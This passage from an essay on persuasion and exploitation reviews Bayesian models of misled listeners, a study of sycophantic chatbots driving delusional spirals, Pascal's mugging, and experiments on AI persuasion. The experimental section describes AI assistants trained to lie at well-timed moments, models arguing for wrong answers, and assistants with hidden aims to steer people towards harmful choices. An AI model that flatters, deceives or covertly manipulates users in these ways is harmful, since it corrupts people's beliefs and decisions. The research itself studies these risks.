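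Some of these exceptions are far-fetched, and Ahmed and Salow still think in *Don't Look Now* that looking first is rational when it lets a person's act depend on the answer to a question. But the assumption about interpreting evidence matters a great deal for persuasion, because a message's value as evidence depends on why the speaker sent it, and speakers often lie about that.

### Mistaking the speaker

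Kamenica (2019) limits the theory of Bayesian persuasion to listeners who understand how the information they receive is generated. Suppose instead that the prosecutor reports every defendant as guilty, and the judge mistakes him for an impartial investigator who is always right. She convicts all 100 defendants and is correct in 30 cases, when she would have been correct in 70 without him.

This is an exploit, since the prosecutor knows that his reports make her verdicts worse, while she convicts because she expects to be doing justice. Yet her reasoning is sound, because anyone who was sure that the reports were accurate should convict. So a false belief about the speaker is enough to make a listener exploitable, even if she reasons perfectly.

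An ideal reasoner can learn that she was wrong about a speaker only if she gave that possibility some probability at the start. If the judge starts out 99% sure that the prosecutor is accurate and gives a 1% chance that he always says "guilty", six guilty reports in a row should make her about 93% sure that he always says it, because an accurate prosecutor would produce that run less than once in a thousand times. If she had started with a probability of exactly zero, no number of reports would raise it.

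The woman with the savings is worse off than this judge, because a fraudster needs to deceive her only once and she may never hear from him again. A long conversation with the same speaker should help a listener notice a bias, but it also gives the speaker more chances to mislead her.

### A hundred rounds with an agreeable chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied such conversations by simulation. They wanted to explain why some people have come to believe outlandish things after talking to chatbots for a long time. In their model, a listener is unsure whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. In reality it is true. Each round has four steps:

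1. The listener states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot tells her one thing. An impartial reply is one of the two facts, which the bot picks at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
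4. She updates her belief, and the next round starts.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading chatbots. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The listener began with 50% confidence in the falsehood, and the researchers counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever she reached 99%.

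A naive listener assumes every reply is impartial, so each fact she hears shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 in the direction it points. To become 99% confident in the falsehood, she has to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. If the bot really is impartial, this happens by chance in less than 0.8% of conversations.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. One was a factual bot, which never invents anything but can choose which of its two facts to mention. The other was an informed listener, who knows the bot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then learns about the bot and the claim at the same time.

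| Listener | Bot | Rate of catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent facts | Rises with sycophancy and reaches 50% when every reply is sycophantic |
| Naive | Only selects true facts | Lower, but still rises with sycophancy and is already above the impartial rate at 10% sycophancy |
| Informed | May invent facts | Much lower, above the impartial rate from 10% to 50% sycophancy, and falling from 60% |
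| Informed | Only selects true facts | Lower than for naive listeners, but above the impartial rate from 20% sycophancy upwards |

The paper's charts have a different vertical scale for informed listeners than for naive ones, so two curves that look equally steep can represent very different numbers of deluded listeners. Several of the increases for informed listeners are statistically significant, but with 10,000 conversations per setting, even a small difference can be significant.

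The 50% figure arises because the bot supports whatever the listener says. When every reply is sycophantic and the bot can invent facts, nothing she hears depends on the truth. Her first opinion is equally likely to be right or wrong, so about half of listeners end up sure of the falsehood and half sure of the truth.

To check that flattery caused some of the harm, and not just false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made random claims regardless of the listener's opinion. This bot misled naive listeners less often at every rate above zero. Informed listeners were usually misled less often too, except when at least 80% of the replies were random, because random claims are harder to spot than constant agreement.

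### How true facts can mislead

A person who checked everything the factual bot told her would find no lies. Suppose the bot has two facts and, whenever it can, chooses one that supports what she has just said. If she has just stated the falsehood, it gives her a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. If she has stated the truth, it does so only when both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time.

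A listener who is evenly split states each opinion half the time, so 40% of the facts she hears are misleading, the same share as from an impartial bot. But as she leans towards the falsehood, she states it more often and the bot supports it more often. Once she is more than about 71% confident in it, most of what she hears is misleading. She passes that point once she has heard three more misleading facts than accurate ones. If these conversations had no time limit, about 15% of naive listeners would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood.

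The informed listener resists much better, since she can notice that the bot keeps agreeing with her and give its replies less weight. A bot that invents facts is easier to detect when it agrees too often, so it becomes less dangerous to her above 50% sycophancy. The factual bot misled informed listeners more often than the bots that made things up, so Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

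### The one-in-99 limit

The way Chandra and colleagues set up the model limits how often the informed listener can go wrong. In an imagined set of 20,000 conversations about whether vaccines are dangerous, they really are dangerous in 10,000 and safe in the other 10,000, which matches the listener's starting belief of 50%. Each bot has a random sycophancy rate between 0 and 100%, which matches her starting belief about bots. Each conversation stops when she first becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, if she ever does.

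Her starting beliefs match the way we set up the conversations, so she is right in at least 99% of those we stop, apart from chance variation. The same principle limited the prosecutor to 60% convictions. Vaccines are dangerous in only 10,000 conversations, so she can be right in at most 10,000 of those we stop. She can be wrong at most once for every 99 times she is right, so she is wrong in at most about 101 conversations, or about one in 99 of the 10,000 in which vaccines are safe.

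This limit applies to the average over all sycophancy rates, so she can do worse at some rates if she does better at others. It also depends on her being right about how sycophantic bots tend to be. If real bots' rates were spread evenly between 50% and 70%, but she still considered every rate equally likely, the limit would rise to about 5%.

The title of the paper therefore needs qualifying. "Ideal" describes how the listeners update their beliefs, but the naive ones start out wrongly certain that the bot is impartial, like the judge who trusted a one-sided prosecutor. The informed listeners are closer to most readers' idea of an ideal reasoner. On average, they become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, which is roughly the error rate that 99% confidence should imply. Some accounts omit this distinction. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, for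 example, summarises the result under the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion".

Chandra and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't blame such episodes on lazy or irrational thinking. Their model supports this, because a reasonable person can easily be wrong about how a chatbot chooses its replies. Small rates also matter when a product is popular. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. However, the listener in the model has no other source of information. In real life she could ask a doctor, though people deep in such a conversation may not want to.

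### Pascal's mugging

So far the speaker has succeeded by giving the listener a false picture of himself. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging suggests that a speaker could exploit some perfect reasoners even though they hardly believe him. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in 2007. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise.

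In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger offers to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at perhaps one in 1,000, which makes it a bad bet. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount, but Pascal thinks that payment is much less likely.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸, so the expected value of accepting is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, and Pascal would give up the equivalent of only one. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

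If the mugger has no magical powers and knows it, all four conditions for an exploit hold. The bond salesman had to make his buyer nearly certain, but the mugger can promise a large prize as easily as a small one, and the larger the prize, the less Pascal has to believe him.

Bostrom gave his Pascal some unusual values to make the argument work. To him, two thousand happy days are exactly twice as good as one thousand, and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. He is also indifferent to risk and to how far off the days are. An obvious reply is to set a limit. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than 10¹⁵ happy days, the offer would be worth at most a tenth of a day. But near the limit, he would hardly care whether a vast number of additional people lived or died, which many people find hard to accept.

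Baumann (2009) replies in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promise grows. Pascal did this when the offer was in livres, and the mugger didn't object. If his belief falls at least as fast as the prize rises, a larger promise never makes the offer better. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general rule of this kind, called a leverage penalty. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that such a rule might lead people to dismiss a claim despite enough evidence to take it seriously.

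Another reply adapts an old objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, that many possible gods might reward different behaviour. Perhaps some other stranger will give Pascal just as many happy days for keeping his wallet. If the tiny chances on both sides cancel out, only the 10 livres matter. This reply works as long as the mugger's speech gives Pascal no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing.

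A forum post, *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, suggests committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. This deals with Yudkowsky's threat but not Bostrom's promise, because the promise looks like a trade that benefits both sides. In *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to the dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value when he plans for future muggings.

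Baumann's reply is probably the best answer to Bostrom's mugger, who can make up any number he wants. It is less effective against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint in a pub. This mugger appeals to plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it. The descendant no longer has to trust him about the size of the prize, but this also means the mugger has to explain why buying him a pint is the best way to help humanity.

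*Notes on Pascal's mugging* (Branwen, 2009) compares an agent that falls for the mugging to a money pump. Most people who discuss the case agree that something must be wrong with such an agent, but they disagree about whether the fault lies in its beliefs or in how it weighs tiny chances of huge rewards. Ordinary people are in little danger, because they would laugh at the mugger and walk away. Some frauds promise a fortune for a small fee, but the victims generally seem to believe the story, which makes them more like the man with the bond than like Pascal.

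### Casper's Achilles heels

A very capable AI system might seem just as safe from the mugger as an ordinary person, since it could presumably see anything that we can. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, challenges this assumption. He proposes that even a system far more intelligent than people could keep a weakness that leads it to make obviously bad choices when somebody sets the right trap. To count as an Achilles heel, a weakness must meet four requirements:

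- designers can put it into the system, on purpose or through training;
- it stays there over time;
- it causes failures in rare situations;
- it does little or no harm to the system's performance in ordinary ones.

One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game. The prize starts at $2 and doubles every time a fair coin lands heads, and the game ends at the first tails. There is a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, a 1/8 chance of winning $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A system that cared only about expected money would pay any finite price to play, though it would win more than $1,000 only about once in 500 games.

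The trap works only if the system believes the other side can pay. If the other side has about a billion dollars, the game is worth only about $31. As with Pascal, sensible doubt about the speaker removes most of the danger.

Casper also describes procrastination traps. Suppose a system can take its winnings or toss a coin that triples them on heads and wipes them out on tails. Another toss is always worth 1.5 times the current winnings on average, so a system that judges each toss separately will never stop. After ten tosses it has about one chance in 1,000 of still having anything, and if it keeps going it is certain to lose everything eventually. Even if the offer is honest, the system would do better to refuse it unless it can make itself stop.

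Casper supports his proposal with a survey of paradoxes, which shows that such weaknesses are conceivable but not that capable systems have them. KataGo is a real example of a very strong system with a gross weakness, but it misjudged board positions rather than following a faulty decision rule. Casper also admits that some of these weaknesses may not last. A system that understands decision theory might recognise the trap, and one that builds a successor could leave the weakness out. He thinks a system with a flawed decision rule would often choose to replace the rule if it had the chance before the trap was set.

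## Experiments with speakers and systems built to persuade

The program that learned to beat KataGo could practise against a fixed copy of it, but no such copy of a person exists. As a partial substitute, researchers train a model to predict how people choose, let an attacker practise on the model, and then test the attacker on real people. These experiments mostly measure how far a system can steer someone's choices. Others measure changes of opinion, and a few test whether listening to a persuader leaves people worse off.

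### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built attackers for three computer games. For each game, they first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict a player's next choice from records of people playing normally. The networks were tiny, with ten memory cells for one game and three for another, according to *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

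They then froze the network and used it as a practice opponent for a second program, the adversary. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or won next, and it learned by trial and error which sequences produced the behaviour its designers had chosen. After it had practised for hundreds of thousands of steps, they tested it on people recruited online. In two of the games, the frozen network also tracked each person's choices so the adversary could adapt to them.

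In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the game, so neither side was better overall. Even so, 157 players chose the side the adversary was promoting 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected without steering. Once a player had settled on that side, the adversary placed the other side's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to look there. When some simulated players tried the other square once, won nothing and went straight back, the adversary put a reward on the square they had just left.

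The adversaries worked much less well on a kind of chooser they had not been trained on. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary trained on human choices on a standard learning algorithm, it achieved a bias of only 55%. An adversary trained on the algorithm achieved 58% against the simulated humans. The Go attacker was also much less effective against programs it had not trained against.

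Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein had devised the two-square game for a competition in "choice engineering", in which researchers designed reward schedules to bias players as strongly as possible. Some entrants used mathematical models of choice and others used general psychological principles, and a schedule based on a mathematical model won. The result fits the finding that theories of persuasion poorly predict which campaign advertisements will work.

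The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. Rare shapes appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and got no information about how the player was doing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have made players more careful. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

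The third game came closest to exploitation. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them with a trustee. The investment tripled, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled sum to return. The player lost money if the trustee returned less than a third of it. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible as the trustee, repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a trustee that repaid at random.

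Dezfouli and colleagues trained another trustee to equalise the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the method can also serve a benevolent designer. In all three games, however, the players had only pennies at stake, and in the first they had no good reason to resist. The games show that an attacker can practise on a model of people and use what it learns on real people, but not that it could do this with words, which offer far more possibilities than a choice between two squares.

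### An assistant that lies at chosen moments

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied a similar method to groups. They put 75 university students into 25 teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and then divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

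For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it chose each round whether to tell the truth or lie, aiming to do as much damage as possible. Each lie reduced the team's trust in it, so it had to limit how often it lied. When it lied, it backed the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong in that round.

Suppose Anna has the best record but is wrong this time, and only Ben is right. Each of the three students divides 100 points, giving 35 to Anna, 35 to the assistant, 20 to Ben and 10 to the third student. If the assistant agrees with Anna, the team scores 60 out of 300. If it had agreed with Ben, the team would have scored 165 with the same division of points. The assistant's lie also makes Anna's mistake look as if somebody else had confirmed it.

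Musaffar and colleagues tried two ways of predicting how much the students would trust the assistant. One was a psychological model in which trust rises with each success and falls with each failure, and the other was a neural network trained on the teams' behaviour. Attacks based on either method damaged the teams, but the one that used the neural network was more dangerous. The students did give fewer points to the assistant's answers as they saw more of its mistakes.

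This meets the definition of an exploit in a small way, since the students wanted a high score and the assistant's designers set it up to lower that score. But Musaffar and colleagues judged the attacks by comparing each team's later rounds with its first ten. An assistant that simply became less accurate would also have lowered the team's score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of well-timed lies. The assistant also gave answers rather than arguments, so the experiment tested misplaced trust more than persuasive speech.

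### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about ten proposals for British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, admitting more immigrants or raising the state pension age. Most people have views on immigration, whereas a player choosing between the left and right squares has no reason to prefer either.

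Each listener first rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were told to persuade by providing information.

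Every group of human persuaders except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for a first prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues found the "selected" laypeople by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

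| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in listeners' agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
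| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points, while the advertisements from the 2016 presidential race had an effect equivalent to just over one point. But an advertisement lasts only seconds, and these listeners were paid to take part in a conversation. Among listeners who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

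Some individuals could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies. The most persuasive was a coached debater, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about four points below the AI's. The estimation method pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were nominally above the AI's at the usual statistical threshold, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

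The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own old conversations to see how far each one had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

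Slowing down the AI and shortening its replies worked much better. In the first study, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI systems write about 51 words per reply and take about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

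### More information, or a flaw in the listener?

The tie suggests that the AI systems had won by telling people more. If they had instead discovered special phrases that disarm people, they should have kept some advantage in short messages. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Listeners rated the restricted AI nearly 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, though they found it more human. Groups of persuaders that made more claims generally changed more minds.

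However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, so they still made fewer than five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully or made up the difference in some other way. The limits also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

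Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the claims, and inaccurate ones were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from the inaccurate ones. Nobody can check 37 claims about pensions or border policy in 14 minutes, and comparing the claims with what they already believe helps only listeners who know something about the subject. AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

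Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, fast messages may also leave people little time to think of objections, as with the distracted students who found weak arguments more convincing. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, so if this were the main cause, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the researchers surveyed the listeners again. The AI's effect had shrunk a lot but was still detectable, while the humans' no longer was. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans had.

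These listeners apparently gave a one-sided stream of claims much less weight than the naive listener did in the chatbot simulation by Chandra and colleagues. For that listener, 37 facts on the same side would multiply the odds by about three million. The real listeners moved about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison is loose because agreement with a policy isn't a probability.

The AI systems therefore used a familiar weakness. People give some credit to claims they can't check, so a speaker who makes more of these claims is more persuasive. But nobody trained these systems against thousands of simulated listeners to find an equivalent of the ring attack on KataGo. The experiment shows what capable systems can do when instructed to be informative, and a deliberate search may find more effective ways to persuade.

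The human persuaders also worked under restrictions. They couldn't paste in text or start typing before the listener had replied. These rules kept them from using AI-written messages, but a real fraud gang can use a script. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive.

### Real donations

In the last of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether listeners could be persuaded to give up money, which changing an opinion about the monarchy doesn't require. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, whose canvassing operation had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

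In the paper's original results, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.4p compared with the control conversation, and talking to the AI raised it by 17.2p. The revised paper reports that the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and a typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so each conversation cost about £23, far more than it raised. When listeners received another £1 in the follow-up survey, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

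The donation study matters because opinions are an unreliable guide to what people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations full of information did less to produce political action. In the donation study, the AI was better than professionals at getting people to give money. But if the facts the donors heard were true, the gift probably served their goals, so this is steering. It would be exploitation only if the AI had misled them into a gift they otherwise had good reason to refuse.

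### Persuasion that costs the listener money

A quiz makes it much easier to tell when a listener is worse off. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. A fifth of the participants worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

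For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its help "may or may not be helpful".

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
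| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

The cases in which the persuader argued for the wrong answer meet all four conditions for an exploit. Participants would have done better without the messages. They chose the wrong answer because they expected it to pay, and the persuader sent the messages knowing that it wouldn't. Claude lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. Most participants still rejected most of the false advice. They gave the answer a deceptive Claude promoted 46% of the time, compared with 35% for a deceptive human.

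Overall, listening to a persuader lowered participants' accuracy very little. Half of the advice was good and half was bad. Across both halves, people with a human persuader averaged 70.2% correct, the same as people working alone, and people with Claude averaged 68.8%. An ideal reasoner who understood the set-up should have done better with the conversations, or at worst ignored them. These participants did no better because they couldn't reliably tell honest advice from dishonest advice.

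Because sides were chosen at random, the experiment is also a version of Armstrong's test, in which a speaker who can convince people of anything is no guide to the truth. Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12 points and its dishonest ones lowered it by 15. People working alone were already right 70% of the time, so accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise. The honest arguments removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while the dishonest ones spoiled about 22% of their correct answers. By this measure honest arguments had an advantage, though a smaller one than most people would hope for.

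Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argue for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. A version without its usual safeguards was as good at strengthening people's belief as at weakening it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. So requiring accuracy gave the truth an advantage that the listeners' own judgment had not.

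Participants in the quiz learned something about their partner. At first, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a participant stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no such change with human persuaders.

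Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. When the model argued for the wrong answer, people's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. The model misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first experiment had, but it was no better at leading them to the right answer.

The human persuaders were weaker competition than those in the debating study. They were ordinary participants who wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. Claude also used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and Liu and colleagues found that this confident style accounted for some of its advantage. The stakes were small, and few people's pride depends on a trivia answer.

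Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied decisions closer to everyday life. Their 233 participants discussed imagined purchases and personal conflicts with one of three AI assistants. The first was meant to help, the second had a hidden aim of steering participants towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of participants who shifted towards harmful options.

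| Assistant | Purchases | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics added nothing, so the model either could already use them or didn't need them. The helpful assistant differed greatly from the others, by more than 20 points. But even with the helpful assistant, more than a third of participants moved towards a harmful purchase, which suggests that many of them had no firm preference. Nobody bought anything or fell out with a real friend, and people may give up an imaginary preference much more easily than their own money.

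For Google DeepMind's work on harmful manipulation, published in 2026, a much larger sample of just over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India talked to an AI model about public policy, finance or health. When instructed to manipulate, the model changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied with the subject and the country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so an auditor who only counts such tactics in transcripts could misjudge the danger.

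None of these experiments settles Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI and trained human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues used trained persuaders, but their listeners gave to charity. Liu's quiz, in which people lost money by listening, used human persuaders with no training. An obvious next step would be to have the debaters and canvassers act as persuaders in the quiz, with larger prizes for correct answers.

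### Large losses and forewarned listeners

No published experiment has tested whether talk alone can get an adult to make a large sacrifice after a clear warning, when they know what they stand to lose. The quiz gave participants a mild warning, but the stakes were small. The losses in the trust game were real but came to cents, and players had no warning that the trustee would turn on them. In Yudkowsky's role-played games, the listener knew exactly what the other player was trying to do, but there was no comparison group.

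In the best-known experiment on getting people to do something terrible, run in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In one version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. His words were much the same, so a good deal of his power came from being in the room. The volunteers had also been assured that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, and later work on Milgram's records suggests that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

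Researchers could study higher stakes without causing anyone serious financial harm. They could let participants earn £200 over several weeks, tell them that a persuader will try to get the money by deceiving them, and vary how much of it is at risk in a single conversation. If a persuader who gets £1 from half of the listeners gets £200 from hardly any, then small-stakes experiments greatly exaggerate the danger. If the success rate barely falls as the stakes rise, those experiments are a fair guide to it. Nobody yet knows how quickly persuasion weakens as listeners have more to lose, and almost every estimate of the danger depends on that.

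## People talked into serious harm

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes lose their life savings or badly hurt somebody after a conversation. To learn from a recorded case, we need to know what the person believed, which of their goals the act seemed to serve, what other pressures they were under, and how many people refused the same approach. Court files and news reports often cover the first three but not the refusals, because someone who hangs up on a fraudster has little reason to tell anyone.

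### Hoax police calls to American restaurants

For about ten years, until 2004, a man posing as a police officer called restaurants and shops across the United States. He told whoever was in charge that an employee had stolen something, and talked them into detaining and strip-searching her. Sometimes he also directed sexual assaults. According to CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer*, a private investigator documented about 70 of the calls and thought there were more.

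The best-documented case took place at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The appeal court's ruling, *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Acree, 2009), describes how a caller gave a description of a thief, which an assistant manager thought fitted an eighteen-year-old employee. The caller offered a choice between a search in the office and an arrest followed by a search at the police station. The assistant manager took away the young woman's clothes and phone, and staff kept her in the office for more than three hours while she objected and asked to leave. At the caller's request, the assistant manager also brought in her own fiancé, who didn't work there, and left him largely alone with the young woman. The fiancé followed the caller's instructions and sexually assaulted her, and he later went to prison.

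The assistant manager believed she was helping the police investigate a theft, which would have served ordinary goals such as obeying the law and protecting the restaurant. Instead, she lost her job, accepted a misdemeanour conviction without admitting guilt, and suffered severe distress when she learned the truth. If she also cared about not harming her staff, as her distress suggests, the caller exploited her. A jury ordered McDonald's to pay damages to both women.

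The young woman's case is different. She agreed to the search under a threat of arrest that nobody could have carried out, so the caller both coerced and exploited her, like the robber with the toy gun. But she soon stopped agreeing to anything, and the worst harm came from people the caller had persuaded. A measure that counted only harm to the persuaded listener would leave out most of the harm.

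It is hard to see how an assault could have seemed to serve any of the fiancé's goals. The caller may have deceived him into believing the police had ordered it, or the fiancé may have used the orders as permission, which would make him the caller's accomplice. Either way, he was responsible for what he did to the victim.

The circumstances helped the caller. McDonald's trained its staff to cooperate with the police. Its lawyers knew about the earlier hoaxes, but Acree found evidence that management had deliberately chosen not to warn restaurants. The caller also increased the demands step by step over several hours. Expert witnesses in the case agreed that people have a strong instinct to obey authority, but that instinct can't be the whole explanation, since most of Milgram's volunteers stopped early when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

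Some of the staff in Mount Washington refused too. A cook spoke to the caller, told the assistant manager in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and walked out, but then went back to work without calling anyone. Later a maintenance man took the phone, and he and several colleagues recognised the call as a fraud and ended it. Both men testified that they knew from common sense that it was wrong to make an employee undress, according to QSRweb's *McDonald's opens defense in strip-search trial* (2007). Two of the four people whom the caller asked to search or guard the young woman therefore refused. People who haven't already agreed to the earlier steps may find it easier to see through a call like this, but the fiancé, who did the most harm, also arrived late.

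Other restaurants turned the caller away. Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003) reports that staff at an Applebee's near Salt Lake City searched a waitress after he threatened to have them arrested, while two other local Applebee's dismissed him. He was calling collect from a pay phone in Florida, and a sheriff's deputy said real police investigators wouldn't do that. But CBS News mentions incidents at four Wendy's restaurants around Boston in a single month, so his successes weren't always rare.

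Overlawyered, a legal blog, claims that the caller would ring dozens of restaurants until somebody believed him, but nobody knows how many calls he made in total. If one call in three worked, 70 successes would have taken about 210 calls. If one in 50 worked, they would have taken 3,500, or roughly one a day for ten years. One man could have made either number of calls, so we can't tell from the 70 cases whether he was very persuasive or very persistent. We also don't have the caller's own account, because a jury acquitted a Florida man of making the Mount Washington call.

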